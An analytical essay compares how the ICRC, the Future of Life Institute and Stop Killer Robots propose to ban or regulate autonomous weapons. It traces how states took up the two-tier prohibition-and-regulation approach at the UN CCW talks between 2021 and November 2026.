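Human Rights Watch (2021) called the ICRC's and the campaign's frameworks similar, and treated "unpredictable" weapons as those that lack meaningful human control. The two categories mostly overlap, but a predictable weapon can still lack such control. Suppose a drone reliably attacks one type of radar, but nobody can recall it or limit how long it flies. The campaign would ban it outright, while the ICRC might restrict it through its limits on duration and its requirement that a human be able to deactivate the weapon. In practice an army could not lawfully use the drone under either scheme, but under the ICRC's it could fix the problem by adding a timer and an off switch.

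The ICRC and the campaign also define human targets differently. The ICRC's ban covers weapons "designed or used" against people, while the campaign looks at the target profile. For example, a commander might send a vehicle-hunting weapon to a road to kill a general due to drive along it. The ICRC's wording arguably covers this, but the campaign's probably would not.

The three organisations differed more in their reasons than in the rules they proposed. In the press release for FLI's 2021 film, Tegmark called the weapons "cheap weapons of mass destruction". The ICRC also worried about armed groups acquiring them, but its proposed bans did not depend on that concern. Stop Killer Robots worried about what it calls digital dehumanisation, and in its guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), it objected to "converting people into data, to be sensed, sorted and attacked by a machine".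 Moyes raised the same objection at the GGE on 1 October, in Article 36's *Statement on ethical considerations on autonomous weapons* (2021), and added that in other areas of life, societies had already begun to limit automated decisions that harm people.

FLI and Stop Killer Robots both expected autonomous weapons to discriminate. FLI mainly feared machines that could accurately pick out an ethnic group. The campaign shared that fear, but also expected the machines to make more errors with people from marginalised groups. FLI's case also depends more on factual claims. If Scharre is right that defences would work and terrorists could not mount large attacks, FLI's argument from mass killing is much weaker, while the campaign's objection to even one accurate strike on a soldier is unaffected. But a government that does not already share the campaign's idea of dignity has less reason to accept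 that objection.

The ICRC avoided taking sides on the choice of forum. It supported the work of the CCW and said that political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria could complement a treaty. Stop Killer Robots wanted the CCW's December conference to agree to negotiate, and said that if it did not, states would "have to find another way". Human Rights Watch suggested either an independent treaty process or the UN General Assembly. FLI had doubted the CCW since 2020, but before the conference it encouraged its newsletter readers to press their governments by signing an Amnesty International petition (Future of Life Institute, 2021). It now says on its website that states must find another forum.

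### Four weapons under the three schemes

A missile-defence gun on a warship is the easiest case. Its targets are military by nature, it works far from most civilians, and a crew member can switch it off, so the ICRC would allow it within limits that most navies already observe. Article 36 reaches the same conclusion in its leaflet about the Phalanx, a gun of this kind. FLI would also allow these guns, but has been less clear about whether any rules should apply to them. In *Solutions*, directly after introducing the ICRC's call for rules, FLI gives missile defence as an example of military AI that does not raise "such concerns". The ICRC wants to regulate these guns because it does have concerns about them.

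FLI most wanted to ban quadcopters that recognise faces and kill without human approval. The ICRC named armed quadcopters with facial recognition among the systems that could become autonomous weapons, and its ban would cover one that searches for anybody on a long list. A drone carrying a single photograph is harder to classify. Its operator has chosen the victim, though not the time or place, and the ICRC has since written that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A manufacturer could argue that a face is a pre-defined target. The ICRC would presumably disagree, since the drone, not a person, would match the man in the street to the photograph. Stop Killer Robots' advisory note leaves less room for this argument because it expressly covers weapons that target "a certain person" and profiles that use specific biometrics. If the drone must wait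 for its operator to confirm each match and order the strike, it is not an autonomous weapon under any of the three schemes.

An anti-tank loitering munition would be legal under both the ICRC's scheme and the campaign's, as long as its user limited its search area and flying time. Maurer gave tanks as an example of an acceptable target. Article 36 would likewise regulate the Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that can search an area for objects with a particular signature. FLI's ban on weapons that target humans would not cover the loitering munition either.

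If the army reprograms the munition to attack any truck, the ICRC's suggested limit on targets would rule this out, because trucks are not military by nature. The campaign had no such limit, though it wanted users to understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to make legal judgements. Armies want autonomy partly so that a weapon can keep attacking after jamming cuts it off from its operator, but the operator then cannot supervise it or intervene in time, as the ICRC demands.

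The last weapon is an underwater drone that hunts warships for months and updates its own criteria for identifying them. The campaign would ban it because its target profile changes without human approval. The ICRC would very likely ban it too, and now considers weapons that learn in this way likely to be indiscriminate by nature. FLI's 2021 demand would not have covered the drone because it hunts ships, so FLI could have objected only by relying on the ICRC. The position on FLI's current website would ban it directly.

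Suppose the navy now stops the drone from learning at sea and fits a timer. If engineers trained its recognition software on thousands of images before launch, the captain may still not know which features make it fire. Article 36's leaflet gives target profiles built by machine learning as an example of "black box" systems that states should ban. Moyes was more careful in an earlier policy note for Article 36 (2019), which applied the ban only if commanders did not know the actual characteristics that would trigger force. The ICRC asks whether people can "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain the effects, so the drone might pass if it had been tested extensively. The same question arises for an anti-tank munition that recognises tanks with a neural network, and two governments could agree to ban weapons that nobody can control but disagree about whether that munition is one of them.

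## How much of the position did states take up at the UN talks?

States took up the two-tier structure far more readily than the ban on targeting people. By mid-2021, governments that disagreed about the need for a treaty were already dividing autonomous weapons into those nobody should use and those armies could use under conditions. Only a minority put anti-personnel weapons in the forbidden group, and the GGE has never adopted a text that does so.

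### The proposals of 2021

Before the ICRC or FLI asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, some governments had already objected to them. Human Rights Watch counted at least 13 such governments among the 46 that spoke at a GGE meeting in September 2020. Chile went further and proposed prohibiting weapons that "make life-or-death decisions". At the same meeting, the Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries, proposed a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. This two-tier proposal came more than seven months before the ICRC published its recommendation.

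States submitted written views for an informal online exchange in June 2021. Moyes, who followed it for the campaign, saw "clear movement towards a two-tier structure" in several joint papers. But the papers differed on whether the rules should be a treaty or a set of best practices, and on where to draw the line between the tiers.

France and Germany, for example, wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. Their distinction depended on a weapon's degree of autonomy, not its target. A drone that hunted soldiers under some human control would presumably have counted as partially autonomous and stayed legal.

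Another group of states came much closer to the ICRC's position. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay began working together that year, and by September Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine had joined them. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), the ten wanted a new CCW protocol to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and weapons that people could not adequately predict, oversee or explain. This would have written the ban on targeting people explicitly into treaty law. The CCW had about 125 parties, however, and none of the ten was a major military power. Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria joined the group by the end of the year.

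Brazil, Chile and Mexico, which usually spoke together, wanted to ban weapons that made life-and-death decisions, lacked human control, left nobody responsible, or were too complex for a person to understand. A ban on machines making life-and-death decisions could cover an anti-personnel drone as well as a weapon that picks out a crewed tank, which the ICRC would regulate rather than ban. But a government could argue that the commander who launched the drone had made the decision, so the ban did not apply. The group of ten's wording leaves less room for that argument because whether a weapon is banned depends on its target.

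The GGE discussed the choice of target directly. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a proposal to let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military in nature, and not humans, and attributes it to the ICRC "in particular". Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines were in favour. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland were among those that doubted it was legally feasible, perhaps because the law of war allows attacks on enemy soldiers. France expressed this doubt in the same year that it supported two tiers.

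The GGE's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, tried to draft recommendations that every state could accept. He circulated a paper in August, an addendum on ethics followed in late September, and he kept revising the paper until December. The paper used the French and German distinction between full and partial autonomy, which several delegations thought unworkable as a legal test.

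India, Russia and the United States said existing law was sufficient and opposed negotiating a new treaty. Russia and the United States, along with France and Japan, also argued that the law of war does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might improve compliance. Most delegations wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that objected to the term. These objections were more basic than the question of human targets, since a government that rejects any new law has no reason to discuss which weapons the law should ban.

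As a compromise, Portugal suggested a non-binding compendium of the existing rules that apply to autonomous weapons. It said this would not rule out a treaty, but several opponents of a treaty supported the compendium as an alternative. Austria replied that academics and campaigners had already done this work, and the Philippines called it a distraction.

### Why December 2021 produced no negotiations

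The GGE's last meeting of 2021 ran from 2 to 8 December. *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists a draft report from 22 November and further versions dated 6, 7 and 8 December. The GGE was by then revising its report daily but could not agree on substantive recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference.

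That conference opened on 13 December with the same states and the same consensus rule. Human Rights Watch had reported that at least 20 individual states and the Non-Aligned Movement argued for new law in the autumn, but an objection from Russia, India or the United States was enough to block it. The conference renewed the GGE rather than setting a mandate to negotiate, and asked it to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

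### What part did FLI play?

FLI's recorded part in these talks is small. Brakel attended the Sixth Review Conference on its behalf, according to Will Jones (2021) in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*. Jones wrote that FLI had hoped the GGE would accept the ICRC's position in early December, especially the ban on weapons that target humans, but that there was "no consensus of any kind".

Jones also thought that *if human: kill()*, which had over 10 million views, was well placed to influence the delegates, but the view count does not show that any diplomat changed a draft. The newsletter also mentions that a Dutch newspaper quoted Brakel as the Dutch government changed its position on autonomous weapons. The quote is not evidence that Brakel caused the change, and Jones did not claim that it was.

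Reaching Critical Will lists papers that the ICRC, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control submitted to the GGE in 2021, but none by FLI. FLI may still have influenced states through undocumented conversations, but no available source connects the wording of a state's proposal to FLI. The limit to objects is directly attributed to the ICRC.

Similar wording proves little about where states got their positions. Brazil, Chile and Mexico wanted to ban machines that make life-and-death decisions, and the signatories of FLI's 2018 pledge had said that nobody should delegate the decision to take a life to a machine. But many governments and campaigners used such language, and Chile could have taken it from any of them or thought of it independently. The group of ten's ban on unpredictable weapons resembles the ICRC's, and "fully autonomous weapons"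 had been the campaign's term since 2013, but these similarities don't prove influence any better than the one with FLI does.

FLI's earlier work is easier to see in the general case for a treaty. Human Rights Watch cited letters from AI experts and companies, opinion surveys, and statements by Nobel laureates and faith leaders as evidence that the public conscience opposed these weapons. The public conscience has some legal weight because a long-standing clause in the law of war refers to it for cases no specific treaty covers. But FLI's 2015 and 2017 letters did not single out human targets, so they could support a treaty without supporting this particular ban.

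### How the first tier narrowed to existing law

In 2022 several members of the group of ten joined other states in drafting a complete Protocol VI for the CCW, built around meaningful human control. This gave supporters of a treaty a legal text to negotiate from. However, most of the proposals that military powers joined defined the first tier in ways that did not cover the targeting of people.

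Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden submitted a two-tier paper in July 2022. They proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. Few armies would want a weapon outside anyone's command, so the first tier would have required them to give up little. An autonomous weapon that sought out and attacked people under a commander's responsibility would have been regulated under the second tier.

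The United States accepted the term "prohibitions" a year later, when it submitted draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures" with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles were based on international humanitarian law. They would have prohibited weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering, are designed to attack civilians or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. Existing law already prohibits all of these. The articles would have allowed a weapon designed to attack enemy soldiers if its users could comply with existing law.

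In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, so supporters and opponents of one could work on the same text. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group for the next three years, and from 2024 it worked on what Digital Watch describes as a "rolling text" of provisional rough consensus.

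The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how the two tiers had developed. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) It would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that:

- cause unnecessary suffering by nature, are inherently indiscriminate, or are otherwise "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL", meaning international humanitarian law;
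- have effects that their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances.

Another rule forbade targeting civilians or civilian objects. None of these provisions bans targeting people as such. The second provision covers part of what the ICRC means by unpredictable weapons, but ties the prohibition to what existing law requires.

The rolling text has no explicit ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons, so how much its first tier would exclude in practice depends on how each government reads that law. A state that shared the ICRC's doubts about whether autonomous weapons can lawfully be used against people could treat many of these weapons as unlawful, while a state that believed its software could recognise surrender and injury could field the same weapons and claim to comply.

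The second tier was more detailed and followed the ICRC's list quite closely. States "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, make sure people can deactivate the weapons in time, and prevent the weapons from significantly changing their own mission through machine learning. One measure was to keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects".

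Taken literally, those last words exclude human targets, since a soldier is not an object. But "should" makes this only a recommendation. And because its stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians and civilian objects, a government could argue that it did not apply to enemy combatants. The whole text was also provisional, because the GGE had agreed that no point was final until all of them were settled.

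Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel weapons had to decide whether to accept this. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared an earlier version ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. Article 36, which in 2019 had proposed a ban on targeting people, welcomed the declaration in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. It noted that the text had no such ban and thought this "unlikely to be resolved in the near term". It evidently preferred a treaty without the ban to no treaty, at least as a start.

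### The report of September 2026

The GGE had to finish its work in the first week of September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the draft's "structure of prohibitions and regulations" and urged states to adopt it as it stood or strengthen it. States changed the text again before adopting a report by consensus on 4 September.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records reactions to the report. In den Bosch called it "monumental" and listed prohibitions and regulations among its contents. Austria's delegate was far less happy, saying that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Even so, Austria wanted to use the report as the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia also welcomed the report,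 but saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions and thought each state should choose its own form of human control.

According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the adopted elements say that states should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command, set appropriate limits on targets, time and area, and, where feasible, make it possible to stop the weapons. The corresponding measure in the December text did not include "where feasible". The elements' definition also excludes any case in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and when to strike it.

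日本時事新聞 reports that, in the ICRC's assessment, the GGE failed to agree on the content of prohibitions or restrictions and only confirmed general principles of the law of war. The ICRC listed the bans on targeting people and on unpredictable weapons as matters still to be settled in a future protocol. It said the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text, a claim it did not make about the ban on targeting people.

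In den Bosch and the ICRC can both be right. The report may contain prohibitions, but if it only repeats what is already forbidden, its first tier adds no new ones to the law. By September 2026 the GGE had agreed on a version of the two-tier structure that required no military power to give up a weapon it considered lawful.

### The Seventh Review Conference

On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Unlike the CCW, the Assembly can decide by majority, but its call did not bind the conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November.

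Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from the committee's chair, Elmer Schialer of Peru, with 15 days in each of two years and a draft by 2028. The United States proposed a non-binding document, arguing that states could apply it at once and revise it as technology changed. The first version would have been due at the end of 2029.

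A clear majority soon backed Schialer's proposal, according to Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. At the midpoint of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) reported for Newsweek that the campaign's worldwide count was 130.

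None of these figures measures support for banning weapons that target people. A government could back a binding protocol while expecting its first tier to cover only weapons that are already unlawful. The seven countries wanted to leave the remaining disagreements to the negotiations rather than debate them again beforehand. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for a prohibition on weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", but he did not speak for any state.

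Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Over the week, the majority gave way in stages, accepting first an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol" in place of the proposed "protocol", and then the removal of that presumption. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text on the screen would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

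The deletion of "negotiate" drew most of the attention, but the deletion of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more for the two-tier approach. That phrase is the two-tier formula without any detail about which weapons belong in which tier, and Russia would not accept even that. The wide agreement on structure that Moyes had noticed in 2021 was still not consensus.

According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the official final document, published by the UN disarmament office, the GGE must draw up an instrument "without prejudging its nature". It must specify how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, consider whether that law needs codifying and developing, and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, beginning on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. The conference also formally endorsed the September elements. The new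 mandate goes somewhat further than the 2023 one, since the GGE will now write the instrument itself rather than a list of what it might contain.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the outcome as a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a treaty with both of the bans it proposes.

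Tegmark, responding for FLI, complained to the Associated Press that states had settled for a 14th year of talking "while these weapons enable atrocities". In a statement that Løvold quoted, he blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. He objected both times to delay and the lack of binding rules, and did not mention the ban on targeting people in either remark.
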